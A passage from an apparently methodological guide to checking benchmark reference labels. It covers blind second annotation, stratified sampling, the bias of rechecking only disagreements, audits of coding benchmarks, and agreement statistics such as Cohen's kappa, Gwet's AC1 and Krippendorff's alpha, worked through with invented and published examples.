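A paper can also report a count made after blinding has ended. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) audited a cybersecurity benchmark by having two reviewers independently check each of 90 tasks without seeing the existing labels. The audit kept 88 of the 90 labels, but only after its authors had re-examined every conflict and made the final decision themselves. The 88 out of 90 is therefore not the rate at which blind reviewers agreed with the labels.

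The second annotator should not know the hypothesis either. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, found that studies without blinding tend to report larger effects and more statistically significant results. The size of the bias depends on how much judgement the task requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on medical trials, found almost no effect of unblinded assessors when it pooled objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes alone, trials with unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit. Their odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of blinded trials, and a lower ratio favours the treatment. That figure comes from one underlying study and has a wide margin of error, from 0.43 to 0.96.

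The physicists need little judgment to check whether a final answer equals 4.2 joules, but much more to decide whether a bad step shows a wrong law or a misread question. A second physicist who has heard that the model "reasons well but can't calculate" could easily choose error categories that confirm this. Co-authors usually know which result they are hoping for, which is a good reason to recruit someone else.

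### Qualifications and training

If the second annotator can't do the task, disagreement is weak evidence about the first annotator's labels. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared groups of reviewers on 240 skin lesions. Misclassification was lowest when all reviewers had specialist training in skin pathology and highest when all were general pathologists. Even the specialists misclassified many lesions.

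A physics degree may be too broad a qualification in the same way, since a specialist in optics may know little about metal fatigue. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to match the PhD-level experts they hired to the long, AI-written research reports whose claims they would check. Each expert proposed six research questions from areas in which they had published as first author. A model wrote a report on each question, and the expert chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

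The researchers also included hidden test claims with known answers, which made up a quarter of all items. The experts knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they judged only 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 test claims, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 84 percent. The experts' main weakness was therefore accepting false claims, and two annotators could easily share that weakness.

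The second annotator should not have written the codebook, because its author knows what the rules were supposed to mean. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a process in which one group of senior experts writes the standards and a largely separate group, such as tenured scholars or journalists who have covered a subject for decades, applies them. If the second group can't apply a rule consistently, the rule may be badly worded.

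The second annotator should train on items outside the test sample. *EHR-Bench* settled the scope of the task, the possible labels and examples of borderline cases before labelling began. The physics group could set aside 20 other answers from the same model. The second physicist would label them alone, compare the results with written explanations, and ask about any rule that remained unclear. If the second physicist practised on the test answers instead, the discussion would reveal the first labels, and later agreement on those answers would partly reflect memory.

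The first physicist is a poor choice to train the second. Suppose the first has always counted a missing unit as a mathematical mistake, though the codebook doesn't mention units. If the second learns to do the same, the two will agree, but nobody else who uses the codebook will know the rule. Any rule that comes out of training belongs in the codebook. If it changes how some of the 200 answers should be labeled, the first physicist has to relabel them before the comparison starts.

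### The case against blinding

Blind reading takes longer, and some teams have decided it isn't worth it. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two annotators check a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short Polish texts. The team then removed the model's labels and asked the annotators to work independently. Annotation took about 50 percent longer and agreement fell slightly, so the team went back to visible labels for the next 160 texts. If an open check of a physics answer takes 10 minutes and a blind one takes 15, checking all 200 answers blind would take 50 hours instead of 33.

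Hiding the labels takes more time, which is a real drawback, but the lower agreement is not a reason to show them. Two people who start from the same suggestions tend to agree more, whether or not the suggestions are right. The small drop in agreement does suggest that anchoring was weak in this case, although two annotators and 40 texts are limited evidence. The time saved by showing suggestions also varies between tasks, and the crowdworkers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues were no faster with them.

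A better argument for showing the labels is that open review can improve them. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MQM Re-Annotation* with professional translators who marked errors in machine translations of news from Chinese to English and from English to German. Three translators marked each document from scratch, then one reviewed their own marks and the other two reviewed each other's. Translators also reviewed marks made by automatic systems. They could delete, change or add marks, and the researchers did not tell them who or what had made the existing ones.

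Reviewers helped mainly by finding missed errors. For every 100 marks by a colleague, they added 59 in the Chinese-English translations and 55 in the English-German ones. Even translators who reviewed their own marks added 30 and 41. Some additions may not be real errors, but rankings of the translations also became more consistent after review. In English-German, two separate sets of marks agreed on how to rank a pair of translations 57 percent of the time before review and up to 66 percent after it.

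The researchers planted false error marks in one document per language pair to test whether reviewers trusted the existing marks too much. They chose one or two words that none of the three translators had marked and labelled them as a major error of a random type. They expected reviewers to keep almost none of these false marks.

| What reviewers did with the planted errors | Chinese-English | English-German |
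|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed them | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Left them unchanged | 12.8% | 24.8% |

A few reviewers account for much of the problem. One English-German reviewer left 78.8 percent of the planted false errors unchanged, while the median reviewer left 13.5 percent. A group that hires only one reviewer could get a careless one and would have no way to notice. The planted errors were also random, so a wrong label with a plausible reason behind it might survive review more often.

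The strongest evidence for open review comes from Huang and colleagues. After the experts had labelled the claims alone, they reviewed verdicts and reasons from three successively better AI agents. Their accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8 to 90.9 percent. In the first round of review, the experts corrected their labels on 32 of the 143 claims and changed right labels to wrong ones on 4. Those 4 were under 3 percent of all the claims, but about one in six of the 23 on which an expert had been right and the agent wrong. On another 16 claims both were wrong, and the experts corrected none.

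A group can use blind reading to measure agreement and then open review to repair labels. The blind reading has to come first, because a reader who has seen a label can't go back to judging without it. Once a blind label is locked, it can be used for the comparison whatever the reader sees next. Huang and colleagues followed this order, as did the engineers in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, who judged each task before using an automated analysis. The later review need not add much time. Huang's team spent about two thirds of the experts' time on the first independent labelling and the rest on three rounds of review.

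A group that has the resources only for open review can still plant some false labels, as Riley's team did, and report how many the reviewer left unchanged. It should remove the planted labels before publishing the reference.

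## Choosing which items to read twice, and how many

A second physicist can read all 200 answers blind in 50 hours. If the physics group can't pay for that much time, it has to choose a smaller set, and how it chooses limits what it can conclude.

### Everything, a random sample or a weighted sample

Reading every answer twice leaves the least doubt. The group then knows exactly how often the two physicists agreed on these answers and can settle every disagreement before publishing. But this doubles the cost of labelling, which is too much for most large datasets.

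In a random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection, so agreement in the sample is a fair estimate of agreement in the whole set. A computer should make the draw. For one part of *How Are Citations Wrong?*, two annotators relabelled 49 citations blind, but each chose which of the other's citations to relabel. This let them cover every error category, but people who pick items by hand may favour clear or interesting ones, so agreement on those 49 may differ from agreement on the rest.

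A random sample may also contain too few of the items that matter most. Suppose the first physicist marked 160 answers correct and 40 faulty. A random sample of 50 would include only about 10 faulty answers, not enough to test four error categories. A stratified sample avoids this by dividing the items into groups, called strata, and drawing from each separately. The physics group could take all 40 faulty answers and 40 of the correct ones, chosen at random.

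The results then need weights. Suppose the second reading shows, once the group has settled the disagreements, that 6 of the 40 "faulty" marks and 2 of the 40 "correct" marks were wrong. That is 8 errors in 80 answers, or 10 percent, but the label error rate for the whole set is lower. Each "correct" answer in the sample stands for four in the full set, so

> estimated wrong labels = 6 + (2 × 4) = 14, or 7 percent of 200

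The estimate depends heavily on those 2 errors. A third would have raised it to 9 percent.

Having a second annotator read only flagged items is the way to find wrong labels with the least work, but it can't show how common they are, because nobody rereads the items that looked fine.

### How many items

Finding no errors in a small sample is weaker evidence than it seems. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 30 still has a 4 percent chance of containing no wrong labels. So a group that finds none in 30 can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For other sample sizes, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. This assumes that the readers notice every error in the sample, but the early reviewers of FrontierMath missed some.

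Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is also imprecise in small samples. If *p* is raw agreement, *c* is the agreement expected by chance and *n* is the number of items, then

> 95% interval ≈ kappa ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) / (1 − *c*)

With 85 percent raw agreement and 50 percent chance agreement, kappa is 0.70. The table applies both rules.

| Items read twice | Highest plausible error rate if no errors turn up | 95% interval around a kappa of 0.70 |
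|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | ± 0.26 |
| 100 | 3% | ± 0.14 |
| 200 | 1.5% | ± 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.7% | ± 0.07 |

Halving the width of the kappa interval requires four times as many items. At 15 minutes per answer, going from 100 to 400 would take the physics group another 75 hours. If the second physicist reads all 200 answers, the group needs the ±0.10 interval only for claims about how well the two physicists would agree on other, similar answers.

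The kappa rule works well on real data. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested how safely Arabic language models respond to harmful requests. Two experts independently labelled the same 1,440 responses as safe or unsafe. They agreed on 85.8 percent, with a kappa of 0.714. The rule predicts an interval of about ±0.036. The paper's own interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the responses, is 0.677 to 0.750, which is almost the same width.

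### The bias in rechecking only disagreements

Evaluators often recheck only the items where a model's answer differs from the reference label. If they then correct those labels and recalculate the model's score, the new score is biased.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 100 of them mislabelled. A model answers 80 percent of the items correctly, and this rate is the same for the mislabelled items. On the mislabelled items, a quarter of its wrong answers match the label. A reviewer who makes no mistakes then rechecks every item where the model's answer differs from the label.

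| Label | Model's answer | Items | Points before recheck | Points after recheck | Points deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Right | Wrong | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong, differs from label | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong, matches label | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **725** | **805** | **800** |

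The model's score starts at 72.5 percent. Rechecking the 275 items where the model's answer differs from the label raises the score to 80.5 percent. This is half a point too high because the reviewer never sees the 5 items where the model's answer matches an incorrect label.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. The 275 disagreements include 195 wrong answers by the model. If a reviewer is persuaded by 10 percent of these wrong answers, the model gets credit for another 19 or 20 answers, and its score rises to about 82.5 percent.

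Rechecking only the items where the model and the label disagree can raise the score but never lower it, because those items are already marked wrong and the ones marked right are not reviewed. Even accepting disputed answers by coin toss would raise the score to about 86 percent. A careless reviewer can therefore produce a higher score than a careful one, and readers may take the larger rise as a sign that the original labels were worse.

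Medical researchers call this practice discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one and use a third test to settle the disagreements. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such tests, advises against using the results to revise the original comparison. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an invented example with 220 patients. The old and new tests agree on 211 of them, or 95.9 percent. The third test agrees with the new one in 8 of the 9 disagreements, and revising the old results accordingly raises agreement to 99.5 percent. But both tests are wrong about 7 of the 211 patients on whom they agree. The new test is therefore right about 212 patients, or 96.4 percent, so the revised figure is less accurate than the original.

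Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, showed that rechecking disagreements can move an estimate closer to the truth or further from it. In the 1,000-item example, the recheck removed most of the error, but it would add error if the model had learned the answer key. Suppose the model repeats the wrong label on 60 of the 100 mislabelled items and is right on the other 40. Its true score is 76 percent and its original score is 78 percent, but a perfect recheck of the disagreements raises the measured score to 82 percent.

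Rechecking disagreements is still a good way to find errors. In the original example, the 275 disagreements contain 95 of the 100 wrong labels, while a random 275 items would contain about 28. The group can also report that the label was right on 180 disputed items, the model on 80 and neither on 15, but it should not present the recalculated score as the model's accuracy. For example, the *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, reports the results of further tests on many of the disputed samples but leaves the original performance figures unchanged.

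If a company compares models after rechecking only the items that its own model failed, the corrected answer key will favour that model over its competitors. For the same reason, the FDA objects to any standard of comparison that depends on the result of the new test.

### Adding a sample of agreed items

To remove the bias, the group can also check a random sample of the items on which the model and the label agree. In the 1,000-item example, a sample of 145 of these 725 items, or one in five, will contain on average one of the 5 shared errors. That error counts as five, and subtracting 5 from 805 gives 800, the true score of 80 percent.

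About a third of the time, a single sample of 145 agreed items will contain none of the 5 errors, and the estimate will stay at 80.5 percent. By the 3-divided-by-*n* rule, up to about 2 percent of the agreed items could still be wrong, so the true score could be as low as 79 percent. If the model had learned the answer key and repeated 60 wrong labels, the sample would contain about 11 of them, and the group could hardly overlook the problem.

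This design can also save work. In an invented example by Hawkins and colleagues, 3,000 patients take a new test and an older one, each either positive or negative, which gives four combinations of results. Two hundred patients from each combination then take a perfect but expensive test. After weighting, the results show that the new test detects 95.6 percent of ill patients, give or take 1.4 points, whereas comparing it with the old test alone had suggested 90 percent. Without dividing the patients into these groups, the same precision would take about 1,450 expensive tests instead of 800.

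*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, calls for more research on whether sampling agreed cases removes enough of the bias. This caution is reasonable, because the calculation by Hawkins and colleagues assumes a final test that is never wrong, and a second physicist sometimes is. Checking agreed items does not correct for a reviewer who accepts too many of the model's mistakes. It helps if the reviewer solves each question without seeing either answer.

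### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which serve as the reference label. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

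The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation that wasn't in the description, such as a specific function name. In 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the description left out. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

If the engineers were right about the 82 faulty tasks, at least 16.4 percent of the 500 tasks are faulty. The audit can't show how many more there are, because nobody reviewed the other 362. Applying the 59.4 percent rate to the whole benchmark would give 297 faulty tasks, which is probably too many, because the audit sampled tasks that a strong model kept failing, and those are more likely than others to have bad tests.

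Some of those 362 may well have faults too. Tests that are too lenient let wrong solutions pass, and tasks with such tests would rarely appear in a sample of failures. A model can also pass an unfair test because it has seen the solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not clearly ask for. It recalled the parameter from its knowledge of later versions of the software.

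Having six engineers review each task makes a missed fault less likely but produces more false alarms. If each engineer wrongly reported a fault in 5 percent of sound tasks, 26 percent of sound tasks would get at least one false report. The extra team was therefore a sensible precaution, but it checked only reported faults, so it could lower the count but not raise it.

In that audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. Separately, AI agents with access to the code investigated the same tasks several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1 percent of the benchmark), and the agent-assisted review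 found 200 broken (27.4 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

These percentages use all 731 tasks as the denominator, but no engineer reviewed the 445 unflagged ones, so the estimate is right only if the filter missed very few broken tasks. The five engineers could have tested this by each reviewing the same random sample of 60 unflagged tasks, which would have added only 300 readings to the 1,430 they had already done. If they had found no broken tasks in the sample, at most about 5 percent of the unflagged tasks, or 22, could plausibly be broken. Based on the engineers' judgements, the rate for the whole benchmark would then be between 34 and 37 percent.

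The unflagged tasks would also have served as a control. Without them, there is no way to tell how often the engineers would call a sound task broken. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the most common human label on a flagged task. That is hard to reconcile with the 37 flagged tasks the engineers did not count as broken, although a minimum severity for the final count could explain it.

The engineers' fault categories overlapped with the pipeline's in 74 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence than 74 percent agreement between blind annotators would be, because the engineers could consult the pipeline's analysis before assigning a label, although they first formed their own view of each task. They could also choose several categories for one task, which makes an overlap more likely.

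Models can also pass broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3 percent, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged 249 tasks broken, which leaves only 482. The best model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, lenient tests were the main fault the engineers named most often, compared with 4.1 percent for the pipeline. An audit that starts from the tasks models fail would miss many tasks with lenient tests, even though they inflate scores.

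### Error estimates for large datasets

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of agreed items in *SynthAVE*. Their dataset contains 12,726 artificial product descriptions, each paired with a claim such as "colour: silver". The process that generated the descriptions also produced the labels, which record whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. To check the labels, the researchers had 21 automatic judges, made from seven language models with three prompts each, vote on every item.

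The panel's majority disagreed with the original label on 1,416 items, and one expert decided the label for each. An expert also checked 400 of the 11,310 items on which the majority agreed with the original label, including 100 on which the panel was unanimous. The researchers then weighted the error rate in each stratum by its share of the dataset.

| Stratum | Share of dataset | Errors before expert review | Errors after expert review |
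|---|---|---|---|
| Panel unanimous, matches label | 36.3% | 0% (0 of 100) | 0% |
| Panel split, majority matches label | 52.6% | 4.0% (12 of 300) | 4.0% |
| Majority differs from label | 11.1% | 66.8% | assumed to be 0% |
| **Whole dataset, weighted** | | **9.5%** | **2.1%** |

Counting only the errors among disagreements would have put the original error rate at 7.4 percent. Checking a sample of agreed items added about 2 percentage points to that estimate. The panel's accuracy needs the same correction. The paper reports 95.0 percent, which counts the panel as right on every agreed item. Subtracting the estimated errors among those items leaves about 93 percent.

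Both zeros in the last column are best-case estimates. Finding no errors in 100 unanimous items is compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent among all unanimous items, which would add up to 1.1 points to the total. The other zero assumes that one expert made no mistakes on the 1,416 disputed items. A 5 percent error rate on those items would add nearly 0.6 points. Scarinci and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single expert is the main limitation of their method.

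A second annotator relabelled the 400 agreed items blind and reportedly gave the same label as the first on 395, which leaves 5 differences. But the first annotator had rejected the panel's label on 12 items and the second on only 5, so they must have differed on at least 7. At least one of the published counts must therefore be wrong. The second annotator would in any case have been more useful on the disputed items, where the reference label depends on one person's judgement.

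Abdelnasser and colleagues used a blind second reading of a sample to decide whether the rest of their 10,754 potentially harmful prompts needed two annotators. Two native Arabic speakers with safety expertise independently judged a random 500 and agreed on whether a prompt was harmful in 94.4 percent of cases (kappa 0.820). The researchers considered this good enough to have one annotator label each of the other 10,254 prompts, which cut the total number of prompt labels by 47.7 percent compared with labelling every prompt twice. They kept double labelling for all 1,440 model responses, which they used to measure the accuracy of automatic safety classifiers.

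The random sample also gives an idea of how many errors to expect in the single-labelled prompts. The two annotators disagreed on harmfulness for 28 of the 500. If each prompt has one right answer, at least 28 of their 1,000 judgements were wrong, or 2.8 percent. At that rate, the 10,254 prompts would contain at least about 290 wrong judgements. The researchers could settle the 28 disagreements because they knew which prompts to look at, but single labelling doesn't show which of the other prompts are mislabelled.

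## Measuring agreement between two annotators

When the second physicist has finished, the research group can count how often each pair of marks occurred. Two annotators and two labels give four counts, and every agreement statistic is calculated from them. The table gives two invented outcomes for 200 answers. In Table A the model is weak, and about half of its answers look faulty. In Table B it is strong, and each physicist marks only 20 answers faulty.

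| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicists mark "correct" | 90 | 165 |
| Both mark "faulty" | 80 | 5 |
| Only the first marks "faulty" | 20 | 15 |
| Only the second marks "faulty" | 10 | 15 |

### Raw agreement, kappa and agreement on one label

Raw agreement is 170 out of 200, or 85 percent, in both tables. Some of those matches would occur even if the physicists never read the answers. Cohen's kappa removes them:

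> kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each physicist gave the same number of "faulty" marks but placed them at random. In Table A, the first physicist marks 50 percent of the answers correct and the second 55 percent. By chance they would both mark "correct" on 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5 percent and both mark "faulty" on 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5 percent, so *p*ₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. In Table B, each marks 90 percent correct, so *p*ₑ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and kappa is 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17. The physicists agreed on 170 of the 200 answers in Table B, six more than the 164 expected by chance.

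The group can also measure agreement on the "faulty" label alone. It doubles the number of answers that both physicists marked faulty and divides the result by the total number of "faulty" marks from both physicists. That gives 160 / 190 in Table A and 10 / 40 in Table B.

| Statistic | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement on "correct" | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement on "faulty" | 84% | 25% |
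| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Gwet's AC1 (explained below) | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The raw agreement of 85 percent doesn't show that the physicists in Table B rarely picked the same faulty answers. Agreement on "faulty" does show this, but it includes agreement by chance. Random marks would reach 47 percent in Table A and 10 percent in Table B. Kappa corrects for chance but doesn't show which label had low agreement or whether the disagreements all ran one way. If the first physicist had marked all 30 disputed answers in Table A faulty and the second had marked none of them faulty, kappa would still be 0.71, although the first would clearly be applying a stricter standard. Publishing the four counts takes one line and lets readers calculate all these figures.

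### When one label is rare

Many researchers see a low kappa next to high raw agreement as a defect of kappa, and the literature calls it the kappa paradox. The usual alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. If *q* is the average share of items that the annotators mark faulty, then

> *p*ₑ for AC1 = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

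AC1 is based on the assumption that annotators guess on only some items, and that a lopsided set of labels suggests few guesses. With two labels, its chance term cannot exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains. In Table B, *q* is 0.10, so the chance term is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.67 / 0.82 = 0.82.

Kappa's chance term for the same table is 0.82. When both annotators use "faulty" equally often, the chance terms of kappa and AC1 add up to 1, so as the label becomes rarer, the agreement expected by chance rises under kappa and falls under AC1. AC1's assumption makes sense if the rare faults are obvious. But two people who each marked a random 10 percent of the answers faulty would agree on about 82 percent of all the answers and get an AC1 of 0.78, only slightly below the physicists' score in Table B.

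*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarises the dispute. It cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is an advantage when there are few items. It also cites Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 measures something different and can't simply replace kappa. Table B supports the objection, since an AC1 of 0.82 doesn't show whether the physicists recognise the same faults.

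Kappa does answer that question, more directly than its reputation suggests. If the annotators use the rare label equally often, a little algebra gives

> agreement on the rare label = kappa + *q*(1 − kappa)

For Table B, the formula gives 0.17 + 0.10 × 0.83, or 25 percent. When *q* is small, the last term is close to zero, so kappa is roughly the agreement on the rare label. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators said yes to the label "Complete" in only 11.8 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. By the formula, when one annotator said yes, another agreed about 48 percent of the time.

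Kappa breaks down when the rare label almost never appears. If one annotator gives every item the same label and the other doesn't, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is exactly 0. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media. If both annotators give every item the same label, kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, correctly reports some of its statistics as undefined after both annotators gave every item the top score. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about 13 of 14 models. It also reports 0.00 for one on which they agreed about all 14, which must be an error, because kappa under complete agreement is either 1 or undefined. A kappa of 0 in such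 samples is not evidence that the annotators were guessing. The samples have too few examples of the rare label to tell, and the remedy is to collect more of them.

### A real case: 97 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.60

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models, in twelve languages, who invented the radio, the telephone and other things that several nations claim. One outcome was "erasure", where a response presents a single inventor as settled fact and mentions no rival. Two language models each annotated the same 62,093 responses from nine of the eleven models. They agreed on 97.0 percent, with a kappa of 0.602. The paper attributes the modest kappa to "the rarity of erasure rather than disagreement".

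The published figures let us roughly reconstruct the four counts. The main annotator, GPT-4o mini, found erasure in about 4.5 percent of these nine models' responses. Given the raw agreement and the kappa, the second annotator, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, must have found it in about 3.4 percent.

| | Gemini: erasure | Gemini: no erasure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini: erasure | about 1,500 | about 1,300 |
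| GPT-4o mini: no erasure | about 600 | about 58,700 |

Gemini confirmed only a little over half of the responses that GPT-4o mini had coded as erasure. The two annotators therefore often disagreed about the rare label, but the raw agreement figure doesn't show this because it includes 58,700 easy cases. The choice of annotator also changes the estimated erasure rate by about a quarter.

The same pattern appears within single languages. The annotators agreed on slightly more responses in English (96.9 percent) than in Hindi (96.0 percent), but kappa was much lower in English (0.424) than in Hindi (0.721). By the formula above, agreement on erasure was about 44 percent in English and 74 percent in Hindi. Erasure was rarer in English, so the same number of stray codes would make up a larger share of all erasure codes. The lower agreement therefore doesn't mean that the annotators read English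 less well.

The paper's main finding, about which inventors a response names, is safer. The annotators agreed on 98.4 percent of decisions in that task, with a kappa of 0.954, and neither label was rare. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that two models can share blind spots, and they call for human coders to check a sample.

### Ordered grades, several annotators and missing labels

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. That suits labels with no order, such as "misread question" and "wrong physical law", but when labels form a scale, it ignores how far apart the two annotators' labels are. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalysed diagnoses by two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans. Each had classified the records of 149 Winnipeg patients as certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists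 agreed on 64 patients, or 43 percent, and plain kappa is 0.21.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

> weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, each disagreement counts as the number of steps between the two labels, so "certain" against "possible" counts 2. The neurologists' disagreements add up to 110 steps, against 177 expected by chance, and weighted kappa is 0.38. Quadratic weights square the steps, so the same pair counts 4. The total is then 168, against 353 expected by chance, and weighted kappa rises to 0.52. Because the choice of weights can change kappa this much, researchers should make it before they see the results. Quadratic weights make most sense when a large disagreement does far more harm than several small ones. In the geospatial study, one set of ratings reached a quadratic kappa of 0.912 because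 the raters were never more than one level apart.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. If *m* people label an item and *n*ⱼ of them choose label *j*, then

> agreement on the item = Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / (*m*(*m* − 1))

Fleiss' kappa, which can handle more than two annotators, starts from the share of pairs of annotators who agree on each item. If two physicists mark an answer faulty and a third marks it correct, one pair out of three agrees. The average of these shares over all items is *p*ₒ. The sum of the squares of each label's share of all labels given is *p*ₑ. Kappa is then calculated with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. Every item needs the same number of labels. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) calculated Fleiss' kappa separately for each quality that its annotators rated. It was 0.63 for completeness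 but between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevancy, clear structure and keeping to the scope, a difference that a single pooled figure would have hidden.

Krippendorff's alpha also covers data with gaps, for instance when three physicists each read a different but overlapping part of the 200 answers:

> alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between labels of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if everyone's labels were mixed together. The calculation leaves out items with only one label. Researchers can count all disagreements equally or weight them by distance, as in weighted kappa. Alpha is close to Cohen's kappa when two annotators have labelled every item, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, equates the two. They differ slightly because kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies. The Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain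 multiple sclerosis in 56 percent of patients and the New Orleans neurologist in 30 percent. For their diagnoses, alpha with equal weights is 0.18, compared with 0.21 for kappa.

### Why no threshold certifies a reference

Papers often describe kappa in words: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. The words come from Landis and Koch, who needed terms to discuss their multiple sclerosis example. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for any purpose.

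Their own example shows that the labels mean little unless the reader knows which statistic was used. Agreement on the same 149 pairs of diagnoses is "slight" by alpha, "fair" by plain kappa and "moderate" by quadratic kappa. In Table B, agreement is "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore warns against applying the bands to AC1.

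Sampling variation can also move kappa from one band to another. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends resampling the data many times and reporting how often kappa falls in each band. If Table A had only 50 answers in the same proportions, roughly a third of the resampled kappas would fall outside the "substantial" band.

A threshold may also be applied to the wrong reliability figure. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, below the level Krippendorff regards as reliable. But the study analyzed averages over a panel of annotators. Those averages had a reliability of 0.802, so they may have been an adequate reference even though single grades would have been a poor one.

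*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that how much agreement is enough depends on the use. The "substantial" kappa of 0.70 in Table A might be enough to distinguish a model that gets half of its answers right from one that gets nearly all of them right. Because at least 7.5 percent of the physicists' marks are wrong, it would not be enough to distinguish two strong models whose scores are a few points apart. Even a perfect kappa does not rule out errors that both annotators made.

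### Estimating errors from disagreements

The 7.5 percent comes from the count of wrong marks in the first section. If *d* is the share of items on which the physicists disagree and *s* is the share on which both are wrong, dividing that count by the total number of marks gives

> average error rate = *d*/2 + *s*

With 15 percent disagreement, the average is at least 7.5 percent.

Estimating *s* requires assumptions. Suppose both physicists have the same error rate *e*, err independently, and are as likely to misjudge a correct answer as a faulty one. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, so *d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*), and

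> *e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2

For *d* = 0.15, the error rate *e* is about 8.2 percent, and both physicists are wrong on *e*², or about 0.7 percent, of the answers. Out of 200 answers, each physicist would mislabel about 16, including one or two that both mislabel.

This estimate is the same for both tables, but the errors matter far more in Table B. Under these assumptions, only about 4 of the 200 answers in Table B are truly faulty. The first physicist marked 20 as faulty, so about 16 of those marks are wrong. The label error rate is 8 percent overall but about 80 percent among the answers marked faulty. A breakdown of the model's mistakes based on those marks would mostly describe correct answers.

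Now suppose instead that the physicists never mark a correct answer as faulty but often miss a fault. If 80 answers are faulty and each physicist independently notices a quarter of the faults, both will find 5, each will find 15 that the other missed, and both will miss 45. This again gives the counts in Table B, but each physicist's error rate is now 30 percent, and the model's true accuracy is 60 percent instead of 98.

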